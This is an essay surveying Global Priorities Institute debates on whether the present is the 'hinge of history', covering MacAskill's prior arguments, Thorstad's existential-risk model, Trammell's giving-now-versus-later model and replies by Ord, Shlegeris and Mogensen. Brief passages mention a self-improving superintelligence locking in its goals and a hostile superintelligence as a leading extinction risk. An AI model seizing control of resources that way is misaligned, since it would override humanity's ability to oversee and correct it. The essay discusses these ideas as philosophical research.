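# The Global Priorities Institute on the hinge of history and on political institutions for future generations

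## Parfit's claim and the choice between giving now and giving later, 1984 to 2019

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its staff worked in philosophy, economics and psychology. Its *History of GPI* describes its mission as tackling unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood, and getting other academics to take up those questions. Two 2020 papers in its working paper series concern people who will live far in the future. In one, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that people alive today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live. In the other, Tyler John and MacAskill proposed changes to make governments attend to future generations.

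Both papers belong to the literature on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend strong longtermism, the view that in many situations an action's long-run effects matter most. Their case uses expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. They calculate the expected number of future people the same way. If humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century, that number is 100 trillion, over 10,000 times the number alive now.

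With numbers like these, small changes in the odds of survival are very important if people matter equally whenever they live and it is good for future people to exist. This explains the interest in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence could halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. If the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, that would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each.

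### What Parfit claimed

Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who shaped much of this thinking, compared two wars in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) takes up this comparison. Parfit also wrote in the 1984 book that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and for that reason he called the part of moral theory about future generations the most important part.

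Parfit returned to the idea in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He said that science had changed the world faster in the previous two centuries than ever before, and that people would soon have even greater powers over their surroundings and their successors. If they acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. In a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015, Parfit said that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, not only of humanity.

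These are assertions more than arguments. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) collects all three statements and notes that Parfit's written work offers no case for or against them. Parfit does give one short argument in the 2015 talk. Many things could end human history, the simplest being a large asteroid, and protection against a good number of them requires settlements beyond the Earth, so the situation will be less critical once people have spread out. This argument works well for asteroids but much less well for dangers that people create. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a GPI working paper, David Thorstad (2022) cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that put natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and existential risk from all sources this century at one in six. If these estimates are roughly right, eliminating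 the natural risk would barely reduce the total.

### Two views that would support Parfit

MacAskill describes two more detailed views of history under which Parfit could be right. One is the Time of Perils view, which holds that extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science, gaining the power to destroy themselves almost at once, and then either learning restraint or perishing. On this view, the period began on Earth with nuclear weapons, and synthetic biology may soon add pathogens capable of killing everyone. If humanity survives the next few centuries, people will by then be wise enough to handle their technology safely, or will live on several planets. Ord describes the view at length in *The Precipice* (2020).

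High risk this century is not enough to support Parfit's claim. If the danger will be even greater in a later century, that century may matter more than this one. People now must also be able to reduce the danger, because a risk that nobody could reduce would give a donor no reason to act.

The Value Lock-In view concerns what kind of future humanity has, as well as whether it has one. It holds that a coming technology will let whoever controls it keep their values in force for the rest of history. MacAskill associates the view chiefly with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their account, the technology is artificial intelligence beyond the human level. A machine that can improve its own intelligence gets better at improving it further, and perhaps within days or weeks surpasses all of humanity combined. Its goals,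 or those of the people who control it, then determine what happens to every resource within reach. MacAskill's earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), gives a more general version, credited to Carl Shulman, in which the decisive moment comes when people learn to engineer the next generation's values through AI, genetic engineering or some advanced form of brainwashing.

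### Why the danger has to pass

It is natural to think that the higher the risk of extinction, the more there is to gain from reducing it. Thorstad shows that this can fail, using a simple model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed. Let each century that humanity survives have value *v*, let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century, and write *V* for the expected value of the whole future. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospect again, so

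*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risk alone. The chance of survival rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving the risk this century is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because *r* cancels out. With a higher *r*, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future after this century is shorter by the same factor. The whole expected future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

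By the same calculation, extinction risk limits how much it matters to lock in humanity's values. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity would be expected to live under permanently fixed values for about four centuries before going extinct.

Reducing risk can be worth much more if the danger is temporary. Thorstad supposes that a 20% risk per century lasts for a limited period and then drops, and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. That value is 0.1*v* in the simple model, but 160*v* if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century. It is this high only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk falls only to 1% after two centuries, the value drops to 1.6*v*, and if the danger lasts twenty centuries, it is 3*v* even with a later risk of 0.01%.

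Thorstad doubts that either will happen. Sagan and Ord give few details of how humanity will become wiser, and better technology could as easily raise the risk as lower it. Thorstad thinks the best argument for a coming drop is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, while most people worried about extinction would say it comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the danger, which is a large omission given how much the Value Lock-In view depends on AI.

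*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the future keeps a very large expected value unless one is close to certain that risk will never fall to nearly zero. Thorstad's own figures partly support this, since a 1% chance of the 160*v* case contributes 1.6*v*, sixteen times what the simple model allows. The model does show that anyone who thinks extinction risk is high and reducing it is astronomically valuable must also assign some real probability to the danger passing.

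### Giving now or later

This matters to donors because they can invest their money now and give it later. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. The world economy will also grow, but if the fund's return is one percentage point above economic growth, its share of the economy still becomes seven times larger. And if civilisation may last billions of years, waiting two centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future the donor hopes to improve. MacAskill's definition of investment includes both saving money and spending time to increase the number of impartial altruists.

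Philip Trammell, an economist at GPI, combined the question of when to give with Parfit's in *Philanthropy Timing and the Hinge of History* (2019), a talk given in San Francisco that June. In an interview about "patient philanthropy" on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he recalled that about five years earlier, effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, had debated whether to give now or later. Most were thinking about global poverty and a delay of about a decade, but the economist Robin Hanson had considered saving for centuries. Trammell used land as an example of what patience can buy, saying that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning a plot outright, so the right to the plot from year 100 onwards costs only about 10%.

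Trammell's basic model has few parts. Let *x*ₜ be the amount a donor spends in year *t*, and let η measure how quickly returns diminish as spending rises. A scale factor *a*ₜ captures how good the opportunities of that year are. The good done in year *t* is then

*a*ₜ × *x*ₜ^(1−η) / (1 − η),

or *a*ₜ × ln *x*ₜ when η = 1, in which case every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The donor multiplies each year's good by e^(−δ*t*), where δ is the discount rate, and chooses the spending plan with the largest total, while whatever is unspent earns interest at a rate *i*. A patient donor does not care less about people because they live later. For such a donor δ stands for the yearly chance that the money never does its work, because of a war, a confiscation, or trustees who abandon the original aims.

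If opportunities are equally good in every year, the best plan is to spend a constant share of the fund each year, (*i*η − *i* + δ)/η. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces the result to Frank Ramsey's work of 1928 and credits Trammell with this form of it. With η = 1 the share is δ, so a donor who discounts at 2% spends 2% of the fund a year, and one who discounts at 0.1% spends 0.1%. When opportunities vary, the donor with η = 1 divides the starting fund among the years in proportion to *a*ₜe^(−δ*t*). Apart from discounting, a year with ten times the scale factor *a*ₜ gets ten times as much of that fund.

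A small donor, whose gifts are too small to bring down returns, faces a simpler comparison. With no discounting and a 5% return, giving now beats waiting 200 years only if *a* is more than 17,000 times higher today. If the price of doing good rises along with the world economy, *a* need only be about seven times higher. The result also depends heavily on δ. A 2% yearly chance of losing the fund would be more than enough to favour giving now over waiting, since such a fund has less than a 2% chance of lasting two centuries.

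In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) adds other donors to the model. When impatient people fund the same cause, a patient donor often does best to invest everything and let them spend first, unless the donor is rich enough to subsidise the others' later spending. Trammell concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should usually invest most of their resources.

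### Influentialness and the hinge of history claim

MacAskill calls the scale factor *a* influentialness, meaning how much expected good a unit of resources can do at a given time if someone spends it directly. He applies the measure to particular people at particular times, because a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot use the opportunities open to a rich donor elsewhere in the same year. In the 2019 essay, one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, to be spent on direct work, to a longtermist living then than to one living at the other time. A century full of great events need not be highly influential in this sense. Far fewer people lived in the seventeenth century than in the twentieth, so each may have had more influence.

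A person's influence depends on how much good they could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they kept silent. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have had the chance to redirect all of human history, but with no way of knowing this, they could not have turned resources into expected good. MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential. A later generation can therefore be more influential than this one even with worse opportunities, if it understands them better.

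The calculation uses our own probabilities, even when the people who would receive the resources will know more than we do. Suppose you have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for a unit of resources, which yields 1 unit of value if you choose correctly and nothing otherwise, and someone in the future will have an 80% chance. Spending the resources yourself is worth 0.6 and passing them on is worth 0.8, so you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to pass them on. If value is proportional to money, you could lose a quarter of the fund on the way and still break even. The same method applies when the opportunities themselves change. If your best option is worth 1, and a successor has an even chance of an option worth 2 or one worth 0.5, the successor's prospect is worth 1.25 and you should pass the money on. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the prospect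 is worth 0.65 and you should spend now.

MacAskill excludes investment from his measure of influence so that he can compare spending with saving. An early generation can always save its money and pass a larger sum to a more influential one, so if saving counted, compound interest alone could make the earliest people rank as the most influential.

MacAskill's hinge of history claim is that we are among the very most influential people (say, the top million) out of the astronomical number who will ever live. The claim is separate from longtermism, although MacAskill observes in the 2019 essay that longtermists tended to hold both, with many giving at least a 30% probability to this century being the most influential ever. A longtermist who rejects the claim can still invest for a more influential time. The claim is also bolder than Parfit's, which concerned the next few centuries rather than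 the people alive today. MacAskill narrows it on purpose, because a donor has the same reason to save whether the peak is a century or a thousand years away. His main argument starts from the very low prior of such a bold claim, meaning the probability one gives it before weighing the specific evidence. The GPI philosopher Andreas Mogensen later objected that people had not traditionally understood the hypothesis as MacAskill defines it.

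## The argument from a low prior, 2019 to 2020

MacAskill first estimated this prior in September 2019, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He took a trillion years, roughly when the last stars will form naturally, as the longest civilisation could last, and gave it a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. That gives an expected future of at least a million centuries, so he put the prior for this century being the most influential at 1 in 1 million. Later centuries have fewer people after them to influence, so he also tried spreading the probability over only the first tenth of the centuries, which gives 1 in 100,000. He then raised his estimate to between 0.1% and 1%, because we live early in history, on a single planet and at a time of very fast growth, but he said this range felt "very made-up and very unstable".

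William Kiely, a reader who replied under the essay, found a mistake in the first step. If humanity dies out this century, no later century can be more influential, so, leaving past centuries aside, the chance that this century is the most influential must be at least as high as the chance of extinction in it. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of ending this century and otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. MacAskill's method divides 1 by the expected number of centuries, about 900, which gives 0.11%. The correct method averages the chances in the two cases, 10% × 1 + 90% × 1/1,000, which gives 10.09%.

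MacAskill conceded the point. But nearly all of that 10% comes from the case where history is about to end, and being the most influential century in a short history matters little to a longtermist. In March 2020 he added a correction to the essay, saying that if civilisation lasts *n* centuries, the prior that this one is the most influential is 1/*n*. The claim to test, he wrote, is that we live in the most influential century and also have an enormous future ahead.

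### The corrected argument

In the 2020 paper, MacAskill counts people instead of centuries. He relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were chosen at random from all the people who ever live. He applies it separately to each possible size of the total population, so he does not need to say how likely each size is. If *n* people ever live, the prior chance of being among the *m* most influential is *m*/*n*. Similarly, the prior chance that someone in Scotland is among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

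If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, with only a billion people in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. If people also settle 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with the same population per star, the number is a trillion trillion. The chance of being in the top million is then 1 in a million trillion, about as likely as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. Even with only 100 trillion people to come, the chance is 1 in 100 million.

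Evidence can overcome even a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards had a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet you are right to believe the order you see. MacAskill also objects that the hinge of history claim is "fishy", as a pack dealt in perfect order, from two to ace in each suit, would be. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other, but there is a good rival explanation, which is that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if you had given that only a one-in-a-million chance beforehand, you should be almost certain of it once you see the cards.

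People who think they live at the hinge of history may have reasoned badly. MacAskill gives two reasons to suspect this. Present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want more done to prevent extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. He quotes Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages."

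MacAskill uses Bayes factors to measure how much evidence the claim needs. A Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. (A footnote in the paper gives the formula for the odds after the evidence instead, but this does not affect the argument.) Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 changes the odds from about 1:100,000,000 to 1:9, which takes a factor of about 11 million. MacAskill gives the rounder figure of 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for significance, *p* = 0.05, gives a factor of about 3, and the statistician Harold Jeffreys called a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments for the Time of Perils and Value Lock-In views are informal and rest on neither data nor well-understood mechanisms. MacAskill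 doubts that they deserve much more weight than a good trial.

The comparison with a trial is weaker than it looks, because ordinary observations often have enormous Bayes factors. Reading the winning numbers in a newspaper can raise a lottery player's probability of having won from 1 in many millions to near certainty, since the paper would hardly ever print those numbers if they had not come up. The strength of evidence depends largely on how often people would see equally good evidence if the claim were false. In the 2019 essay, MacAskill supposes that people at the true hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that in one of the past hundred centuries people would have seen equally convincing signs and been wrong. He thinks this is conservative, given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the two world wars. The Bayes factor is then 1/0.01, or 100, which raises a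 prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000.

### Ord's falling prior

In a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, MacAskill split the hinge of history claim into two parts, that a very short period settles most of how the future will go and that this period is now. Toby Ord had already argued, in the comments under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, that such a period would probably come early. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once. If either happens in one century, it cannot happen in a later one, so the prior should fall over time instead of staying level.

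How fast it falls depends on the chance of such an event in each period. If that chance is known and constant, the probability that the event first happens in a given century falls exponentially. If it is unknown, one has to average over its possible values. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

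1/(*n* + 2).

Ord prefers a prior named after Jeffreys, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It leads to

1/(2*n* + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 by Jeffreys' prior. But Ord thinks time should be counted in lives, because very few people lived in most of those centuries. By his figures, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which makes *n* about 20 and the chance roughly 5% or 2.5%. Modest evidence could then push it above 10%. Ord adds that even people unsure which prior to use should take this seriously. If they give his prior a weight of only 10%, it contributes 0.5%, which is 5,000 times MacAskill's 1 in 1 million.

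MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule goes wrong for similar claims. The first person who ever lived would have to be 50% sure of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. The answer also depends on when one starts counting. Starting from the industrial revolution gives this century a chance of about one in five, and starting from the first mammals gives about one in two million. And the chances do not add up. If exactly three people ever live, their chances of being the most influential come to

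1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4,

although one of the three must be the most influential.

Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, or for other rankings in a population of known size. He would use it where an early event rules out later ones. This also explains why the chances for the three people sum to only 3/4, since the remaining quarter is the chance that the event happens to none of them. That makes sense for a lock-in of values but not for a rank that somebody must hold. Ord also said that the starting point matters much less when one counts lives, because early populations were so small.

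MacAskill pointed out that he and Ord were partly discussing different claims. Ord's rule gives the chance of a decisive event this century, while MacAskill wanted the chance of being among the most influential people. Ord thought the two were closely linked, since if humanity ended next century, it would be no surprise that this century or the next was the most influential. He also objected that MacAskill's prior seemed to rule out extinction or lock-in next century almost regardless of the evidence.

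Ord's prior also has a serious problem, which he admitted when another reader asked about it. It implies that a lock-in or extinction should already have happened. By Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through *n* periods without such an event is 1/(*n* + 1), so the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries was only 1 in 2,001. MacAskill added that someone unsure which prior to use should count those uneventful centuries heavily against Ord's, and Ord agreed that this might reduce or remove the effect of mixing the two priors.

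How much the weight on Ord's prior shrinks depends on how time is counted. Suppose again that this weight starts at 10%, and that the rival prior makes an uneventful past almost certain. If time is counted in centuries, the weight falls to about 1 in 18,000, and Ord's prior hardly matters. If time is counted in lives, the past is about 20 periods long, and Ord's prior gives a 1 in 21 chance that they all pass without the event. The weight then falls to about 0.5%, and Ord's prior contributes a probability of roughly 1 in 4,000. That is far below 5%, but 250 times MacAskill's 1 in 1 million.

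Another reader averaged over many simple patterns that influence might follow through history, taking into account that people can affect only what comes after them. This reader estimated about a 2% chance that the most influential moment will fall in the next ten centuries, and a more than 50% chance that it is in the past. Divided evenly, that 2% would be 0.2% per century, which is within MacAskill's range.

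In the paper, MacAskill leaves Ord's proposal out of the main text and calls it a red herring. He agrees that there are reasons to expect earlier people to be more influential, but treats them as evidence to weigh after setting the prior. Building these reasons into the prior instead would give the same final probability, if both calculations were done correctly.

### Is it more surprising to be early or to be influential?

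Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that MacAskill had misidentified what was surprising. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion, and the chance of being among the 10 billion most influential is only ten times smaller. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so if the future is vast, we already know that we are extraordinarily early. The remaining question is how likely early people are to be influential. Shlegeris found it quite plausible that they are, partly because, as Parfit argued, humanity will be safer once it has spread beyond the Earth.

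A reader of Shlegeris's argument, Lukas, put it as a formula. Let *H* be the claim that a person is among the ten billion most influential, and *E* the fact that they are among the first 100 billion. Then

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*)/P(*E*) = P(*E* | *H*)/10.

The probability no longer depends on the size of the future. If half of the ten billion most influential people live early, a random early person has a 5% chance of being one of them. For MacAskill's top million, the same calculation gives only a 1 in 200,000 chance. But a rich, educated donor who is already trying to improve the far future is more likely than a random early person to be in that group.

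MacAskill called this formula exactly right and agreed that our earliness is a reason for an enormous update, but he still thought the update too small to justify spending now instead of saving. Greg Lewis, another participant, asked how this fitted with the demand for extraordinary evidence. MacAskill's estimate was still around 0.1%, and getting there from 1 in 100 million takes a Bayes factor of about 100,000, a thousand times what Jeffreys called decisive. If informal points about our place in history can justify an update that large, it is hard to see why arguments about a particular danger could not justify a further factor of about 100, which would take the estimate to 10%. I think this is the most damaging objection to the paper's use of Bayes factors. It means that one has to examine the arguments about AI or pathogens to find out whether they are that strong.

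Shlegeris thought that anyone who refuses to believe we are exceptional should conclude that we are not really early, either because the future is short or because we live in a simulation. MacAskill had made a related argument in the 2019 essay. He thought our descendants would especially want to simulate the most influential period, so people who seem to live in it are more likely to be simulated, and simulated people can probably do little about the long-run future. Carl Shulman answered that the real people of that period could affect so many lives (say 10^60, compared with 10^50 simulations of those people) that they would still account for most of the expected value of acting.

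The revised paper avoids another of Shlegeris's objections. The original essay gave humanity a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. If every century carries the same risk, this implies an extinction risk below one in a billion per century, which is implausibly low. The revised argument makes no assumption about how likely a long future is, and Shlegeris accepted that his objection did not apply to it. MacAskill explained that he doubted only the combination of a vast future and our being among its most influential people. He could therefore accept that extinction risk is high today, since high risk alone does not make people influential. Shlegeris maintained that his other objections, including the one about earliness, still applied.

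He also argued that the low prior counts against saving, since compound interest would let people today do far more good than almost anyone who comes later. MacAskill replied that a patient donor needs to believe only that saving now does more good than spending now, not that this is the best time in history to save. That is the right comparison for the donor, but a 17,000-fold return would still give today's donors exceptional power, and the low prior was supposed to make us suspicious of such conclusions.

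### The next thousand years

Someone might accept this argument but say that it changes little, because our time could be enormously influential without being the most influential. MacAskill gives two answers. First, the account of superintelligence associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky makes its arrival the decisive moment in all of history, so anyone who finds that claim incredible has to reject the account. Second, if a later time will be even more influential, a longtermist has a reason to save money for use then.

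The second answer works only if the money can reach the time it is meant for. In response to the 2019 essay, Lewis had pointed out that a donor does not need to compare the present with every other time. Nobody can send money to the Reformation, and few would count on a fund lasting a million years. In the paper, MacAskill therefore also considers a narrower claim, that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live in the next 1,000 years. He warns against treating that limit as certain, because even a small chance that a fund lasts much longer and comes to own a large share of the world's wealth could have great expected value.

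The narrower claim is far more plausible to begin with. If 100 billion people live in the next 1,000 years, the prior chance of being in the top million is 1 in 100,000, and raising it to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 11,000 instead of 11 million. But the best evidence for the original claim does not help here. We live early, on a single planet and during fast growth, which sets us apart from people a million years from now but may not set us apart from people in 2200 or 2300. MacAskill thinks these facts would support any time in the next few centuries about equally well.

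This version should guide a donor, because it compares the present with the times when the donor's money might actually be spent. It also makes most of the dispute about priors irrelevant, since everyone in the comparison lives early in a long history. A donor who thinks the claim is probably false may still have reason to spend now. Lewis imagined starting with a 1 in 1 million chance that the crucial moment falls in this decade, then finding evidence that raises it to 1%. If you don't expect to be that confident again for a thousand years, he argued, perhaps you should drop everything and act, even though you are 99% sure that it is a false alarm. MacAskill accepted the reasoning but found the case hard to imagine, because someone who gave this decade a 1% chance would need to be confident that the chance was much lower in each of the next 99 decades.

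## The argument from growing knowledge and the replies to it, 2020 to 2026

MacAskill's second argument in the 2020 paper does not depend on a prior. It extends a trend from the past into the future:

1. The influentialness of comparable people has risen over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown.
2. Knowledge and opportunities will keep growing.
3. So the people to whom we could pass our resources will probably be more influential than we are.

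To support the first premise, MacAskill asks whether we would want a well-educated European in 1600 to spend money on doing good directly or to pass it on to us. People in 1600 knew nothing of the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes and could not have prevented it. They believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. MacAskill puts the most weight on their moral beliefs. They thought slavery was natural and gave women and people of other races and religions a lower moral standing, so they would have chosen very different causes from ours. He allows one possible exception, that they could have shaped lasting values, for instance through religious institutions.

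The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, but MacAskill reaches the same conclusion. Scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, the study of how to value bringing people into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book, and MacAskill doubts that anyone would reliably have put preventing extinction first without it. He finds the same trend in efforts to help people alive at the time. In the 1920s nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicine for the world's poorest people. By the 1970s donors could, and eradicating smallpox was very cost-effective, but they had no reliable way to identify such successes in advance.

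There is plenty left to learn. Nobody knows how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous amount of value. Parfit himself thought that secular ethics was at a very early stage, and MacAskill points out that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that we are the people best placed to act. The argument does not imply that donors should wait forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits has a little less future left to improve.

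The moral part of the argument depends on whether moral change reflects better understanding or only changing preferences. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill argues that if values are only preferences, a Victorian had good reason to act at once, or to leave money in a fund bound to Victorian values, because later people would otherwise spend the money on aims the Victorian did not share. MacAskill leans towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover, and so expects later people to understand better what is worth doing. A donor who sees only changing preferences should set aside the consideration that MacAskill thinks matters most.

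### What earlier donors could have known

The 2019 essay claimed that even a few decades ago, someone who cared about the long-run future would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Carl Shulman disputed this in the comments. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers of computing had discussed machines as capable as people and the disasters they might cause. Forward-looking people already feared engineered plagues early in the twentieth century. Shulman argued that a movement trying to list the ways humanity could die out would have found both dangers, and could have worked on arms control for biological weapons or on the theory of safe AI.

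MacAskill replied that his claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". He was unsure, though, whether in the 1950s he would have picked out AI rather than a technology that turned out to matter less. The 2020 paper accordingly says that people could have known of such risks in 1920 or 1970, and bases the comparison on how little they could have done about them.

Shulman also objected that MacAskill left out diminishing returns. Influentialness measures how much one more unit of resources can achieve, and the first money in a neglected field usually achieves the most. Founding population ethics or AI safety was worth far more per person than making either field 1% larger today. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time to work directly on existential risk than the present, and expected the influence of each additional donor to keep falling as more people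 took up the cause. If everybody had the right values and knew how to act on them, extra money from longtermists would achieve almost nothing.

This is a serious problem for the first premise, because the growth of knowledge tends to bring in other donors. When people learn about a danger, the first efforts against it become more valuable, but further efforts become less valuable as governments and foundations respond. MacAskill agreed about the founding of fields but expected more neglected fields to appear, giving later donors their own chances to be first. He added that concern for the long-run future might have died out 150 years from now, in which case anyone who had saved for that time would have an outsized effect. In the same discussion, he said that influence rises with pivotal moments and the knowledge to use them, and falls with a larger population, more spending by others, and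 the chance that an earlier event has already settled matters. Knowledge is only one of these five factors, so its past growth alone cannot show whether influence will rise or fall.

### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill grants that two facts about the present support the hinge of history claim. One is that everybody lives on a single planet. If civilisation spreads to other stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a far larger and more scattered society. Today a single disaster could reach everyone, a given sum of money is an unusually large share of the world's total, and one person can communicate with almost anyone else instantly. A message would take four years to reach the nearest star system and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. He thinks the two facts should move people a long way from the low prior.

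He then gives reasons to give them less weight. The yearly chance of an asteroid strike of the relevant kind is about one in a hundred million, astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across, and humanity would probably survive even a major impact. Settling other planets would help much less against the danger that Ord ranks highest, a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people there. MacAskill also thought in 2020 that people might remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and that a civilisation confined to the solar system would still be easy for one group to influence.

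The other fact is the speed of growth, which he considers the best argument for the claim. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2%, output after 10,000 years would be about 10^86 times today's, or 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down, so periods of such fast growth must be rare. They are also likely to be important, because a society that invents things quickly is more likely to discover the technology that decides its future.

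MacAskill says that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000-year period we live in. But if that 10% is spread evenly over those 100 centuries, this century gets only 0.1%. Fast growth makes the present more likely to be the most influential time than the next few centuries only if the growth will end soon. MacAskill adds that rapid change takes away an advantage that patient donors usually have. In a stable world, they can find cheap projects with benefits far in the future that nobody else wants to fund, but such plans rarely last when technology keeps changing.

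### Mogensen on survival

Mogensen (2022) rejects both of MacAskill's arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a GPI working paper that the journal *Analysis* published in 2024. He begins with how the hypothesis is defined. Parfit thought this period decisive because humanity might not survive it. In MacAskill's version, the claim is that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people, which can be true only if humanity survives. Someone who knew the claim to be true would therefore have no reason to worry about extinction this century, which is the opposite of what Parfit meant.

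Mogensen suggests an easy repair, which is to say only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. This leaves room for a high risk of extinction, but it changes the prior. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or later, in millions. By the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats us as a random draw from that population, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/*n* if *N* = *n*. To get the overall chance, one averages over the possible sizes:

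P(top million) = Σ (1/*n*) × P(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*).

Using 1/E(*N*) instead would repeat the mistake that William Kiely found in the 2019 essay. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure for a future of a trillion trillion people was 1 in a million trillion, thirteen orders of magnitude lower.

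Almost all of this probability comes from the short future. If the other 90% goes to a future with MacAskill's trillion trillion people, that future adds 0.9 in a million trillion, about one part in 14 trillion of the total. Even if the long future has only 100 trillion people, the short future still supplies 99.93% of the total. A reader of the 2019 essay had noticed that Ord's prior, which falls over time, likewise made high influence likely only by making a short future likely.

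So Mogensen has the right formula for the repaired claim, but the higher number is of little use to a donor. It would be just as high if there were a 10% chance of extinction that nobody could change. People today would be influential if they could lower that chance, and the prior contains no information about whether they can. For someone deciding whether to save, a 10% chance that nobody will be left cuts the value of waiting by a tenth. MacAskill notes that Trammell's model already includes this risk in the discount rate, so a donor who also counted it as influence would be counting it twice.

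The correction is more damaging to how MacAskill uses his prior. He offers the tiny number as a reason to distrust arguments that we live at a decisive time. Most of these arguments depend on the claim that survival is in doubt, and Mogensen shows that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives no reason to distrust that claim. One could try to restore a low prior by counting the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived, which caps the prior at 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that a donor cannot pass anything on to the dead, and that MacAskill himself thinks we are more influential than any of them.

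### What counts as investment

The belief that people today are the most influential so far is also a problem for the argument from knowledge. If it is true, people today are already exceptional, which should have a low prior by MacAskill's own rule. Mogensen adds that MacAskill compares each past date with the present and says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. Earlier people can also affect everything that later people do, so it is surprising that influence would rise with time. It can rise only because MacAskill's measure excludes investment, which may include whatever past people achieved by shaping us.

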